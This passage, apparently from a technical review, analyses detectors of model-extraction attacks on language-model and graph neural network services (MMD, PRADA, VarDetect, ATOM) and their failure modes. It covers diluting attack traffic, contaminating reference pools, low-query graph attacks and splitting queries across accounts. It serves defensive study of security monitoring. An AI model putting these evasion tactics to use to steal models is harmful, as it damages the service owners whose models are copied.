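| 1,500 queries | 5% | 3.75 | 74.4% |
| 1,500 queries | 10% | 15 | 93.6% |

Each time the attacker halves its fraction of the queries, the owner needs a window four times as long to get the same result. At an attacker fraction of 1%, the window would need 37,500 queries to match the 74.4% in the table.

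Short windows are enough when the attacker's queries make up much of the traffic. In the same tests, MMD caught nearly all windows with an attacker fraction of 50% or 100%, even with only 100 queries per window. An owner could therefore judge each account on short windows and use long ones for the combined traffic of many accounts.

The encoder matters less than the window length. Across five encoders, the FPR ranged from 0.3% to 1.7%, and the TPR at the 5% attacker fraction ranged from 52.0% to 72.1%.

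### Attack queries in the benign reference

An owner who builds a reference pool from past traffic can't rule out that it contains an attacker's queries. Liu and colleagues tested the effect by adding attack queries to the pool and recalculating the threshold.

| Attack queries in the reference pool | FPR | TPR at 5% attacker fraction | TPR at 10% | TPR at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% | 100% |
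| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% | 100% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% | 100% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% | 100% |

The formula for mixed windows explains the pattern in these alarm rates. If a share $c$ of the reference pool comes from the same attack, the signal is proportional to $(\rho - c)^2$, so it depends only on the gap between the attack shares of the window and the pool. A clean window compared with a pool containing 5% attack queries therefore produces the same signal as the reverse. All four cells with a gap of five percentage points show alarm rates between 57% and 63%, and both cells with a gap of ten show at least 90%. When the shares are equal, the detector almost never raises an alarm.

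At 5% contamination, the detector flags most clean windows and almost no windows with an attacker fraction of 5%. The owner would see from the false alarms that something was wrong. Contamination of 1% is harder to notice because it halves the detection of the most diluted attacks without changing the FPR.

If a model's owner treats a public chat log as benign, the reference could include distillation queries. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) examines WildChat-4.8M, a collection of conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their data. In 39% of the conversations, the first 500 characters were identical to those of at least 99 others. One template, which occurred 44,020 times, asked the model to generate synthetic data with marked reasoning steps. Another, which occurred 21,045 times, asked for pairs of questions and answers with step-by-step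 explanations. Both look like ways of collecting training data, though the senders may have had other purposes.

Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a trusted set of queries and controlling which queries are added later. For a new service, the trusted set could come from customers the owner knows, but these customers may not be typical.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

If a service checks 100,000 windows a day and 10 contain an attack, nearly all the windows are benign, so the number of false alarms depends almost entirely on the FPR. The table applies the average rates from the comparison of 14 pairs to this example.

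| Detector | Attacker fraction | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 100% | 10.0 | 300 | 3.2% |
| MMD | 5% | 5.9 | 300 | 1.9% |
| PRADA | 100% | 7.8 | 7,299 | 0.11% |
| PRADA | 5% | 1.9 | 7,299 | 0.03% |

Even MMD, with a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0.3%, produces 30 false alarms for every true one. With PRADA, an analyst would have to examine more than 900 alarms to find one attack.

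In the tests on five pairs, lowering the threshold from the 95th to the 90th percentile raised the TPR at the 5% attacker fraction from 74.4% to 83.6% and the FPR from 0.0% to 1.6%. By the same arithmetic, this change would add about one more detected attack and 1,600 false alarms a day on this service.

Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that intrusion detection works only if the false alarm rate is very low. Erbacher (2022) revisits this argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and thinks that people still lack a clear idea of how low the rate has to be. In our example, half of the alarms would be true if the FPR were 0.01% and the TPR stayed at 100%.

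Showing that an FPR is that low takes a lot of data. If a detector raises no false alarms in 30,000 independent benign windows, the owner can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%. At 1,500 queries per window, those windows contain 45 million queries. Liu and colleagues' figure of 0.3% comes from six false alarms in 2,100 windows. If those windows were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.1% and 0.6%, or about 100 to 620 false alarms a day.

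A large service can collect enough data quickly. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) presents a record of every request to a commercial platform over one year, 6.12 billion from 314,970 users. That is about 17 million requests a day, or 11,000 windows of 1,500, so the platform would need about three days to collect 30,000 windows. An FPR of 0.3% would produce about 33 false alarms a day, which a small team could investigate, while PRADA's adapted rate would produce about 800 a day.

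### Real windows are not random draws

Liu and colleagues drew the windows in the 0.3% estimate repeatedly from the same pools of benign queries, so the windows were not independent. This dependence can be strong. On the medical data, Mahalanobis had an average FPR of 33.3% over the three random splits, with a standard deviation of 47.1 percentage points, which means the FPR was 100% in one split and 0% in the other two. In each split, all 50 benign windows passed or failed together, so they provided little more information than a single window would have. The 2,100 windows used for MMD come from only 42 combinations of pair and split, so the evidence for its FPR may be closer to 42 tests than to 2,100.

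Random draws also vary less than real traffic. A batch drawn at random from a month of queries mixes many customers and times of day, while a real window contains one account's queries or, on the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, about eight seconds of queries from all accounts. The calibration compares random batches with each other, so the null distribution leaves out the differences between customers and between times of day.

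Those differences can be large because a few customers often send most of the queries. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 29 of the 2,412 clients of one Alibaba model sent 90% of its requests. It also traced most irregular changes in traffic to a few top clients, while most other clients behaved predictably. Suppose a translation company's share of a service's traffic rises from 5% to 15%, and its queries are as unlike everyone else's as an attacker's would be. MMD would respond to this 10-point rise as it does to an attacker fraction of 10%, which it detected more than 90% of the time on average.

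Longer windows don't solve this problem, because they reduce the random error but not the translation company's share of the traffic. The owner can get a more realistic threshold by building the null distribution from past windows, each containing the queries of one account or one short period as they arrived. The benign scores would then vary more, which would raise the threshold. Detection of diluted attacks would probably fall below the 59% that Liu and colleagues measured, but the FPR would be closer to what the owner will see in use.

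### When honest use changes

A reference pool also goes out of date. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used MAUVE to compare sets of English prompts from an earlier edition of WildChat. MAUVE is close to 1 when two collections of text are alike and close to 0 when they are very different.

| Sets of prompts compared | Average MAUVE |
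|---|---|
| Random samples of the whole collection | 0.96 |
| Users who differ in when they joined or how much they use the model | 0.61 |
| Earlier and later prompts | 0.54 |
| Different cities or states | 0.05 |

The difference between earlier and later prompts grew with the time between them. A random split of the benign data, which Liu and colleagues used, corresponds to the first row. A deployed detector compares new queries with old ones, which is closer to the third row, and a service that opens in a new country may be closer to the fourth. MAUVE values don't translate into false positive rates, and Liu and colleagues didn't measure how their FPR changes over time, but they warn that drift could make a fixed reference or threshold out of date.

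Some of the change is regular. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, traffic was heaviest on weekday afternoons and evenings. If the mix of queries changes with the volume, a reference built from weekday afternoons could make an ordinary Sunday night look suspicious. The owner can deal with this by comparing each window with past windows from the same hours of the week. Slower changes are harder to plan for. Over the year, the platform's users moved from text completion toward chat, and the number of models in daily use rose from under 100 to more than 400 before falling back.

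Drift would normally raise the scores of many unrelated accounts gradually. If the share of flagged windows rose from 0.3% to 2% over two months, with the alarms spread across thousands of customers, a change in honest use would be more likely than an attack. The owner could check by scoring recent queries from trusted customers against the old reference. If their scores had risen too, the reference would need updating.

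Liu and colleagues recommend recalibrating regularly on recent benign traffic. But the faster new queries enter the reference pool, the more easily a slow attacker can contaminate it. If an attacker sent 5% of a month's traffic unnoticed and the owner rebuilt the pool from that month, the detector would miss the attack the next month and flag most clean windows.

Comparing each account with its own past would avoid some of this trouble. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for six months in 2024 and found that individuals changed their habits very little. The population as a whole changed much more; for example, simple factual questions fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks, while requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Most of the change came from new users, who used Copilot differently from those who had joined earlier. An established account that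 suddenly behaves differently is therefore worth investigating. But new accounts have no past, and an attacker can open as many as the service allows.

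## Why extraction is hard to see when the input is a graph

A detector can judge a photograph or a sentence without knowing about any others. A graph neural network (GNN) classifies connected items, such as accounts that send each other money, and its output for one item depends on the others. Most of the tests in the previous sections work less well on queries to a GNN.

### What a graph neural network computes

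A graph consists of nodes and edges. In a citation network, each node is a paper and each edge is a citation. Each node also has features, a list of numbers that might record which words the paper contains. The most common task is node classification, such as sorting the papers by subject.

Each layer of a GNN mixes a node's numbers with those of its neighbours. In GraphSAGE, one of the designs that Shen, He and colleagues (2021), in *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, describe, the mixing step can be a plain average:

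$$h_v^{l} = \mathrm{mean}\left(\{h_v^{l-1}\} \cup \{h_u^{l-1} : u \in N(v)\}\right)$$

Here $h_v^0$ is the list of features of node $v$, $h_v^l$ is its list of numbers after layer $l$, and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. The network also multiplies the numbers by weights learned in training.

An example graph has eight nodes and the edges 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 4–5, 5–6, 5–7 and 5–8. After one GNN layer, node 2 holds the average of its own features and those of node 1. After two layers, it has also received information from nodes 3 and 4, the other neighbours of node 1. Most GNNs have two or three layers, so a prediction depends on everything within two or three edges of the node.

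### Two kinds of service

In a transductive service, the provider holds one fixed graph and users ask about its nodes. *ATOM* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the user receives the predicted class of the chosen node and can also see its neighbours, their features and the edges among them. In an inductive service, users submit their own nodes and edges. A bank could use one to check its customers' payments for fraud with a model that another company trained.

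The terms "transductive" and "inductive" originally described how a model learns. A transductive model trains on a graph that already contains the nodes it will classify, so its owner has to retrain it when new nodes appear. An inductive model can classify nodes it has never seen.

Whether a service is inductive or transductive matters for detection because it determines what an attacker controls. Users of an inductive service can invent inputs, as they can with an image classifier, while users of a transductive service can only choose which nodes to ask about and in what order.

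### Copying a model of a fixed graph

*Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) defines seven attacks according to whether the attacker already has node features, edges, a separate "shadow" graph from the same field, or any combination of these. The victim models were two-layer graph neural networks that classified papers by subject in three citation networks and returned only the predicted class.

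Without a shadow graph, the attacker queried about 25% of the nodes, or roughly 680 on Cora, 830 on Citeseer and 4,900 on Pubmed. With a shadow graph, the attacker had about 10% of the nodes. The table shows the fidelity of the copies.

| What the attacker has | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features and edges | 89.6% | 84.8% | 89.0% |
| Features | 82.5% | 75.4% | 85.7% |
| Edges | 80.9% | 60.2% | 72.8% |
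| Shadow graph | 79.0% | 71.4% | 81.8% |
| Shadow graph, features and edges | 79.0% | 73.6% | 83.7% |
| Shadow graph and features | 80.7% | 72.7% | 81.8% |
| Shadow graph and edges | 79.1% | 73.1% | 81.3% |

An attacker who has only a shadow graph trains a model on that graph and its labels without querying the victim, so no query monitor could prevent the attack. The model agrees with the victim on 71–82% of nodes because both have learned the same task. A fidelity of 80% may therefore depend little on the victim's answers, although the rows aren't strictly comparable because the victims in the last four trained on only part of each graph.

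In later attacks, the attacker chooses nodes more carefully. In *CEGA* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attacker knows the features and edges of all the candidate nodes and first queries a few at random. In each later round, the attacker picks nodes that are central in the graph, that have uncertain predictions from the current surrogate, and that differ from those already queried. The table shows fidelity on four of the paper's six test graphs, with 20 queries per class.

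| Graph | Queries | Chosen nodes | Random nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics co-authors | 100 | 95.8% | 93.2% |
| Amazon photo products | 160 | 95.3% | 93.3% |
| Amazon computer products | 200 | 90.8% | 88.5% |
| DBLP citations | 80 | 78.5% | 73.9% |

Carefully choosing which nodes to query added only 2 to 5 percentage points on each of the six graphs. Most of the copying comes from the graph and a small number of answers, whichever nodes the attacker picks.

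Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, reduced the budget to ten queries. Their attacker first trains most of the surrogate on the unlabelled graph, without querying the victim, then groups the nodes into ten clusters and queries the victim about the node nearest the centre of each. The table shows the accuracy of one of the three surrogate designs they tested.

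| Method, with ten queries | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, random nodes | 39.1% | 37.8% | 57.1% |
| Training on the unlabelled graph first, random nodes | 52.7% | 63.3% | 69.1% |
| Training on the unlabelled graph first, chosen nodes | 57.7% | 65.6% | 69.9% |
| Victim | 83.3% | 72.1% | 80.0% |

These copies are clearly worse than the victims, especially on Cora. But ten queries are very little for a detector to work with.

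### Copying a model that accepts new graphs

Shen and colleagues carried out the first extraction attacks on inductive GNNs. They gave the victim 20% of a graph's nodes for training, gave the attacker another 30% to use as queries, and tested both models on the rest. On Pubmed, the attacker's share is about 5,900 queries. The victim returned class probabilities, an embedding of each node (the model's internal numbers for it), or a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings. The attacker either knew the edges or didn't, which made six attacks in total. The attacker also had class labels for the query nodes.

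When the attacker knew the edges and the victim returned probabilities, fidelity ranged from 78% to 97% across six graphs and three victim designs. An attacker who doesn't know the edges can guess them from the features. On Pubmed, guessed edges gave 92.8% fidelity against a GraphSAGE victim, compared with 92.4% for real edges. The attack also worked with far fewer queries. In one test on Pubmed, cutting queries from 27% of the nodes to 3%, or about 590, lowered the surrogate's accuracy only from 87.0% to 83.9%.

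Other researchers reduced these requirements. *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues, 2024) reports higher fidelity with fewer queries. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) describes StealGNN, which does not need node features from the same distribution as the victim's training data.

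Podhajski and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker 100 queries and returned only the predicted class. The part of the surrogate that combines information from neighbouring nodes keeps its random starting weights, and only a small classifier on top learns from the answers. Fidelity was 92.7% on the Physics graph and between 73.6% and 89.8% on four others. For Physics, they contrast their 100 queries with roughly 5,000 for the best earlier method. But in their own comparison, two earlier attacks with 100 queries each came within 1.3 points of the new attack's accuracy on Physics. Those attacks also used the victim's embeddings, so the clearer advance is that the new attack doesn't need them.

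Query counts can also mislead because a query to an inductive service can contain any number of nodes. Podhajski and colleagues note that in one attack with generated data, 100 queries contained 250 nodes each, or 25,000 in total. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *GraphIP-Bench* that a query budget doesn't specify how much an attacker can learn from the features and edges around the queried node.

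*Dagger* (Song, Jia and Palanisamy, 2026) argues that earlier studies overstated the danger. It found that the published code for most earlier attacks runs the victim model on the full graph, even where the paper describes an attacker with limited access. The provider of a transductive service has the full graph anyway, so the objection applies mainly to services where users submit their own graphs.

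The Dagger attacker has 5% of the victim's nodes and only the edges among them, so many nodes have no neighbours left. The victim returns only a class, and the attacker doesn't know the victim's design. On Cora, 135 queries produced copies with 74–76% fidelity across four victim designs. On Amazon computer products, 687 queries produced copies with 73–89% fidelity. The CEGA attack reached only 28–45% on Cora with 133 queries, even though it could use information about the whole graph that the Dagger attacker lacked.

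Zhao and colleagues' benchmark of 12 attacks on ten graphs also shows that results vary too much for an owner to infer the risk to one graph from results on another. The strongest attacks exceeded 90% fidelity on most graphs at medium budgets, but the best attacks that used real data reached only about 77% on a graph of words from a Wikipedia article on the Roman Empire, in which connected nodes often belong to different classes. CEGA did well on most graphs where neighbours tend to share a class, but on Amazon computer products its fidelity averaged 54% at the largest budget, with a standard deviation of 33 points.

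### Every query is an ordinary node

In a transductive service, every query is for a node in the provider's own graph, so a per-query filter has no unfamiliar inputs to find. Scores such as energy and Mahalanobis depend only on the input and the model, so a node gets the same score whoever queries it.

An attacker who chooses nodes evenly from the whole graph could still stand out if customers mostly ask about a few popular ones. The owner needs a record of customers' normal queries to notice the difference. An attacker who knows which nodes are popular can favour them too, but will then learn less about the rest of the graph.

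A filter in an inductive service might catch invented nodes, but the attacks by Shen et al., Podhajski et al. and Song et al. can all use real nodes from the same source as the victim's data. Song et al. rule out synthetic queries partly because they expect detectors to notice them, and they describe queries about real nodes as "indistinguishable from legitimate usage".

The evidence doesn't fully support this claim. The attack was run against PRADA, the detector that tests the distances between a client's queries. PRADA raised no alarm at first. It later did, and added noise to some of the answers, but too late to have much effect. The copies' fidelity fell by at most 6 points on Cora and Amazon computer products, and stayed above 91% on Pubmed and Physics.

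PRADA may miss this attack more because it uses so few queries than because the queries look ordinary. In its original form, PRADA needs more than 100 distances before it can raise an alarm, and the first query in each of Cora's seven classes adds none, so the earliest possible alarm would come after about 108 of the 135 queries. The experiment shows that PRADA is too slow for this attack, but not how often it would mistake the attacker for a customer.

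### Neighbouring queries overlap

Batch tests gain most from extra queries when the queries are independent, and nodes that share neighbours are not.

In the eight-node graph, node 1 is the only neighbour of nodes 2 and 3. After one layer of averaging, half of each one's value comes from node 1. If the original features are independent and vary equally, the two averages have a correlation of 0.5. After queries about nodes 2 and 3, a third query about node 1 would overlap with both.

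If $n$ scores each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $r$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + (n-1)r\right)$$

In the earlier batch-test example, an attacker's scores differed from benign ones by 0.3 standard deviations, and averaging 100 independent scores gave a TPR of 91% at an FPR of 5%. If the scores have a correlation of only 0.1 with each other, the standard deviation of the average rises from 0.1 to 0.33 and the TPR falls to 23%. The 100 correlated queries provide about as much information as nine independent ones.

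The dependence between nodes may affect customers' queries more than attackers'. A fraud analyst who follows a chain of payments asks about one neighbour after another, so the queries are strongly related. Wang and colleagues treat this dependence as a problem for the attacker, who gains little from asking about the same neighbourhood twice, so their method spreads its queries out. An attacker's queries may therefore resemble a random sample of the graph more closely than a customer's do. A detector calibrated on randomly chosen nodes could then flag the analyst and miss the attacker.

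This is an argument from statistics. Wang and colleagues tested how dependence affects the choice of queries, but not how it affects a detector.

### No obvious distance

PRADA, SEAT and MMD all need a measure of how similar two queries are. For nodes, that measure has to account for both features and edges, and two nodes can be close by one and far apart by the other. Nodes 2 and 6 in the example could have identical features even though they are four edges apart, as far apart as any two nodes in the graph. Nodes 2 and 3 are only two edges apart but might have completely different features.

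The owner could add the two distances together, but would have to choose a weight for each. The victim's embeddings already combine features and edges, but in the way that best separates the classes. Two nodes in distant parts of the graph can have similar embeddings because they belong to the same class, so a detector that compares only embeddings may not detect that an account's queries are spreading across the graph.

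Checking only node features or only edges is risky. Zhao and colleagues found that strong attacks worked almost as well when the attacker had only one of the two. In the Shen attacks where the edges are unknown, the attacker submits real features with guessed edges, so a detector that checks only features would find nothing unusual. Cheng and colleagues argue that detectors designed for other kinds of data miss the relationships between nodes, and report that ATOM, which uses the graph's structure, outperformed existing detectors that they adapted.

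A poorly suited distance measure can also harm customers. With a defence based on PRADA, Zhao and colleagues measured an accuracy of 78.0% on Pubmed, about the same as when the service returned only the winning class. On Cora, the defence reduced accuracy from 79.6% to 40.2%. They don't separate the effects of the distance measure and the threshold, but their results show that the defence needs testing on each new graph.

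### What two queries reveal

The kind of transductive service that Cheng and colleagues describe returns more than a prediction. When a user of the eight-node graph asks about node 1, the service also shows nodes 2, 3 and 4, and when the user asks about node 5, it also shows nodes 4, 6, 7 and 8. After these two queries, the user has all seven edges and the features of all eight nodes. Both queries are ordinary, and many customers could have reasons to send both.

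The user still has only two predicted classes, but the rest of the graph is useful too. In the tests with ten queries, training first on the unlabelled graph raised accuracy by 12 to 26 points when the queried nodes were chosen at random. The attacker in those tests had the graph from the start, so the result measures how much having the graph helps, not how quickly queries expose it.

How quickly queries expose a graph depends on how many neighbours each node has. The average node has about 4 neighbours in Cora and about 36 in the graph of Amazon computer products. A few hundred well-chosen queries could therefore expose a large share of the Amazon graph's 13,752 nodes, although overlapping neighbourhoods would slow the exposure.

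Song and colleagues doubt that real services would reveal so much, and think users shouldn't be able to see complete neighbourhoods. A provider can return only the class. This slows an attacker who doesn't already have the graph, but does nothing against one who has collected it elsewhere, for example from a public citation database. The Dagger attack shows that an attacker can copy a model without seeing complete neighbourhoods.

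Attacks that use fewer queries leave less time for detection. An attack with 10 queries ends before VarDetect has filled its window of 100, and one with 200 ends long before the MMD detector for language models has collected its usual 1,500. Shorter windows would help only if the attacker's queries differed strongly from those of customers, and the graph makes this less likely.

### What a detector can still see

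One remaining sign of extraction is coverage, or how much of the graph an account's queries reveal. The eight-node graph has 28 possible pairs of queries, and a random pair reveals 4.6 nodes on average. Only the pair 1 and 5 reveals all eight. A customer could choose that pair by chance, but on a large graph, an account is suspicious if it keeps revealing far more than others do with the same number of queries.

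An attacker can't easily avoid wide coverage, because a surrogate learns little about classes it never sees. Podhajski and colleagues found that with small budgets, their chosen queries covered more classes than random ones. Song and colleagues list classes with almost no queries as a basic limitation of their attack. A customer interested in one community of users or one field of research doesn't need wide coverage, but some customers do need the whole graph, such as a company that checks every account once a month.

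A concentration of queries on central nodes is a second sign. Nodes 1 and 5 have the most neighbours in the example, and CEGA gives priority to central nodes when choosing queries. But customers may also query them more often, since well-connected nodes often represent popular products or prominent people. Attackers can also stop favouring central nodes with little loss of fidelity. When Wang and colleagues removed centrality from their method, fidelity fell by 0.2 to 4.3 points.

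The order of queries can help reveal extraction when each query depends on earlier answers. CEGA chooses its queries this way, and Song and colleagues expect its repeated rounds of queries to attract attention. The cluster method by Podhajski and colleagues chooses all its nodes before the first query, so it can query them in any order.

The defender also has to see the attacker's queries together to detect any of the three signs. If the attacker uses one account to query node 1 and another to query node 5, neither account covers more than five of the eight nodes. Zhao and colleagues list detection across users as an open problem for GNNs.

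### Molecules, tables and code

These difficulties don't all apply when each query is a separate graph. For example, a chemist may submit a molecule, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and receive one prediction for the whole molecule. Different molecules share no atoms, so queries don't overlap as they do with neighbouring nodes. The prediction reveals nothing about other molecules, and the chemist can submit molecules that aren't on a list held by the provider. The only difficulty that clearly remains is choosing how to measure the distance between queries, because two molecules can differ in both their atoms and their bonds.

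Shen and colleagues left such models out of their study and expected copying them to require a different approach. The results for node classification are therefore little evidence of how many queries an attacker would need to copy a model that classifies molecules, or how easy those queries would be to detect.

These studies don't test tables or program code either. If each row of a table is a separate customer record, it has no neighbours to overlap with or reveal. But if a service answers questions only about records it already holds, attackers and customers again choose from the same list, so a filter that looks for unfamiliar inputs won't find any. Code inputs could be independent or connected, since a user might submit a self-contained function or ask about one file in a large project whose parts depend on each other.

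## Building and judging a detector for graph queries

An owner who has examples of extraction can train a detector on them instead of measuring how far queries lie from benign data. ATOM, by Cheng and colleagues, is a trained detector for transductive services, which answer queries about one fixed graph. It processes an account's queries in order and predicts after each one whether the account belongs to an attacker. Cheng and colleagues call it the first framework for detecting GNN extraction while it is happening.

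### Simulated attackers and simulated customers

Few query logs from GNN services are available, so Cheng and colleagues simulated attacks with methods from active learning, the study of which items to label when labels are expensive. An attacker faces the same problem, because every label costs a query. They used three methods:

- AGE scores each node by how uncertain its prediction is, how typical its features are and how central it is in the graph. Cheng and colleagues average the score over the node and its neighbours, because a query reveals all of them.
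- GRAIN picks nodes that influence as much of the graph as possible while differing from each other.
- IGP shortlists nodes that are central and have uncertain predictions. It then assumes that the model's best guess for a node is right, and picks the node whose label would most change the uncertainty around it.

The simulated attackers knew 1% to 15% of the nodes and had budgets of 35 to 500 queries. A run counted as an attack if it was long and its surrogate's fidelity exceeded 65%. It counted as a legitimate user if it was short or its surrogate's fidelity was below 20%, so the legitimate users in this data are simulated attackers who stopped early or failed.

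### From a query to a verdict

ATOM averages the victim model's embeddings of the queried node and its neighbours, then multiplies the average by a factor that depends on the queried node's core value. The $k$-core of a graph is what remains after repeatedly removing nodes with fewer than $k$ neighbours until there are no such nodes left. A node's core value is the largest $k$ for which it belongs to the $k$-core.

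In the eight-node graph from the previous section, every node has a core value of 1. Repeatedly removing nodes with fewer than two neighbours removes 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 first, then 1 and 5, and finally 4. Node 5 is removed even though it has four neighbours, because they aren't connected to each other. If we add an edge between 1 and 5, nodes 1, 4 and 5 form a triangle and their core value rises to 2.

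For a node with core value $c$ in a graph whose highest core value is $c_{max}$, the factor is

$$S = 1 + 2\lambda\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda x}} - \frac{1}{2}\right), \qquad x = \frac{\log c}{\log c_{max}}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the scaling. At $\lambda = 1$, a node with core value 1 has $x = 0$ and a factor of 1, while a node with the highest core value has $x = 1$ and a factor of about 1.46. If the highest value is 4, a node with core value 2 gets a factor of 1.24. At $\lambda = 10$, nodes with core values 1, 2 and 4 get factors of 1, 10.9 and 11.0, so the factor hardly distinguishes core values above 1. ATOM worked best with $\lambda$ between about 0.5 and 1. The formula fails on the original eight-node graph because $\log c_{max}$ is zero.

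The scaled embedding $h_t$ of query $t$ goes to a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that keeps a running summary of a sequence. Its input combines the embedding with the change since the previous query:

$$x_t = g_t (h_t - h_{t-1}) + (1 - g_t) h_t = h_t - g_t h_{t-1}$$

The network learns to set the gate $g_t$, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the previous embedding to subtract from the new one. If the previous embedding was (1, 3), the new one is (2, 1) and the gate is 0.75, the input is (2, 1) − 0.75 × (1, 3) = (1.25, −1.25). The running summary is also updated with the detector's previous verdict.

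A classifier then labels the account as an attacker or a legitimate user. Cheng and colleagues train it by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts and penalises wrong ones. The penalty is larger for a missed attack than for a false alarm, and largest when the classifier gives nearly every account the same verdict. Reinforcement learning usually trains a system whose actions affect what happens next, but here the query sequences exist before training starts, so no attacker reacts to a verdict. The experiments therefore don't test the claim that ATOM adapts to changing attack strategies.

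### Results on five small graphs

Cheng and colleagues report recall, which is the TPR, and the F1 score, which combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of alarms that are true:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Wisconsin is a graph of 251 linked web pages, Cornell is a graph of 183, and the other three are citation networks. "Best other trained model" gives the highest score among ten other neural networks, most of them designed for time series.

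| Graph | ATOM: TPR | ATOM: F1 | ATOM without k-core scaling: F1 | Best other trained model: F1 | VarDetect: F1 | PRADA: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 90.9% | 81.5% | 73.4% | 75.8% | 64.3% | 19.0% |
| Cornell | 96.2% | 89.7% | 61.9% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 12.3% |
| Cora | 93.7% | 86.9% | 67.9% | 82.2% | 62.0% | 11.2% |
| Citeseer | 85.7% | 78.9% | 60.9% | 70.1% | 53.2% | 13.6% |
| PubMed | 92.4% | 83.2% | 54.8% | 79.5% | 55.2% | 16.8% |

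ATOM beats VarDetect and PRADA partly because it is trained on labelled attacks and they are not. It leads the best other trained model by only 4 to 9 percentage points. Some of the VarDetect figures are also inconsistent. VarDetect's recall on Cora is 41.6%, which would keep its F1 below 59% even with no false alarms, but the reported F1 is 62.0%. VarDetect can answer "uncertain", and those answers may have been counted differently when calculating recall and F1.

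The k-core scaling accounts for much of ATOM's performance, especially on PubMed, where F1 falls by 28 points without it. This benefit may not extend to other attacks, because all three simulated ones favour central or influential nodes. Wang and colleagues found with CEGA that an attacker can drop that preference with little loss of fidelity.

Cheng and colleagues don't report an FPR. ATOM's F1 and recall imply a precision of 73–84%, but converting that into an FPR requires the share of test sequences that were attacks, which they don't give. The FPR on Cora would be about 11% if a third of the sequences were attacks, and about 2.4% if a tenth were. Either rate would overwhelm a service with false alarms if few of its accounts were attackers.

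### What ATOM may have learned

Because the labels depend partly on length, a detector could do well by counting queries alone. Suppose a run of 35 queries is labeled a customer because it is short, while a run of 140 queries by the same method is labeled an attack. If both begin with the same 35 queries, they differ only in length.

The results fit this explanation. The simplest of the trained models sees only the average and maximum of an account's query features, so it can't count, and its F1 was between 24% and 57%. ATOM also did poorly until it had seen most of a sequence:

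| Share of the sequence seen | Wisconsin | Cornell | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 34.9% | 28.1% | 27.1% | 34.6% | 25.5% |
| 50% | 49.8% | 49.2% | 45.3% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 74.1% | 69.3% | 77.5% | 60.5% | 71.9% |
| 100% | 81.5% | 89.7% | 86.9% | 78.9% | 83.2% |

At the halfway point, at least one other method had a higher F1 than ATOM on Wisconsin, Citeseer and PubMed. These figures don't prove that ATOM counts queries, since any detector improves with more evidence. Comparing ATOM with a rule that only counts queries would settle the question, but Cheng and colleagues don't include that comparison.

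Whatever the cause, late detection is a serious weakness, because blocking an attacker halfway through can protect almost nothing. In one of the attacks that Zhao and colleagues ran on Cora, the surrogate's accuracy was just under 70% at a twentieth of the largest budget, about 80% at a quarter, and about 81% at the full budget.

The test sequences also closely resemble the training sequences. Cheng and colleagues pooled the runs from each graph and used 70% for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing. The three methods, four levels of knowledge and eight budgets allow at most 96 combinations per graph, so many test runs probably differ from a training run only in their budget or random seed. ATOM's scores therefore measure how well it recognises new runs of known methods, not how well it would handle an unfamiliar method. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they used simulated queries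 and leave multi-account attacks to future work.

### Why PRADA scored so low

PRADA's F1 of 11–19% could mean that the distances between graph queries contain no useful signal, or that PRADA's alarm rule doesn't suit them. F1 measures performance at only one threshold, so it can't distinguish the two. Flagging every account would have given a higher F1 than PRADA's on every graph, unless attacks made up less than about 6–11% of the sequences.

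PRADA's precision, again calculated from F1 and recall, was between 9% and 21%. If attacks made up a larger share of the sequences than that, PRADA flagged customers at a higher rate than attackers. Its statistic would then be informative but in the wrong direction, and a two-sided rule could use it.

Short query sequences are another possible cause. With its original minimum of just over 100 distances, PRADA would miss every attack with a budget of 35 or 70 queries. Cheng and colleagues also limit each attack to the nodes the attacker knows, at most 37 on Wisconsin. PRADA still caught 17.5% of attacks there, so the version they tested must have differed from the original. The Cornell settings are even harder to follow, because 15% of its nodes is 27, fewer than the smallest budget.

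The benchmark by Zhao and colleagues suggests that the rule is at least part of the problem. They ran PRADA on ten graphs with one default threshold, and it reduced the fidelity of copies on all ten. Ordinary queries were unaffected on Citeseer, where accuracy was 69.3% with PRADA and 68.8% when the service returned only the predicted class. On the Roman Empire graph, the corresponding accuracies were 19.7% and 42.7%. The threshold therefore penalised only attackers on some graphs but also penalised customers on others. Calibrating it for each graph might help, but the alarm could still come too late, as it did in the test by Song and colleagues.

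### What the theorems on coverage establish

Cheng and colleagues also present theorems about how much of a graph a set of queries covers, counting the queried nodes and their neighbours. Their main bound on the covered share $\beta$ includes the condition

$$\beta \le \frac{|D|\,\delta}{n}$$

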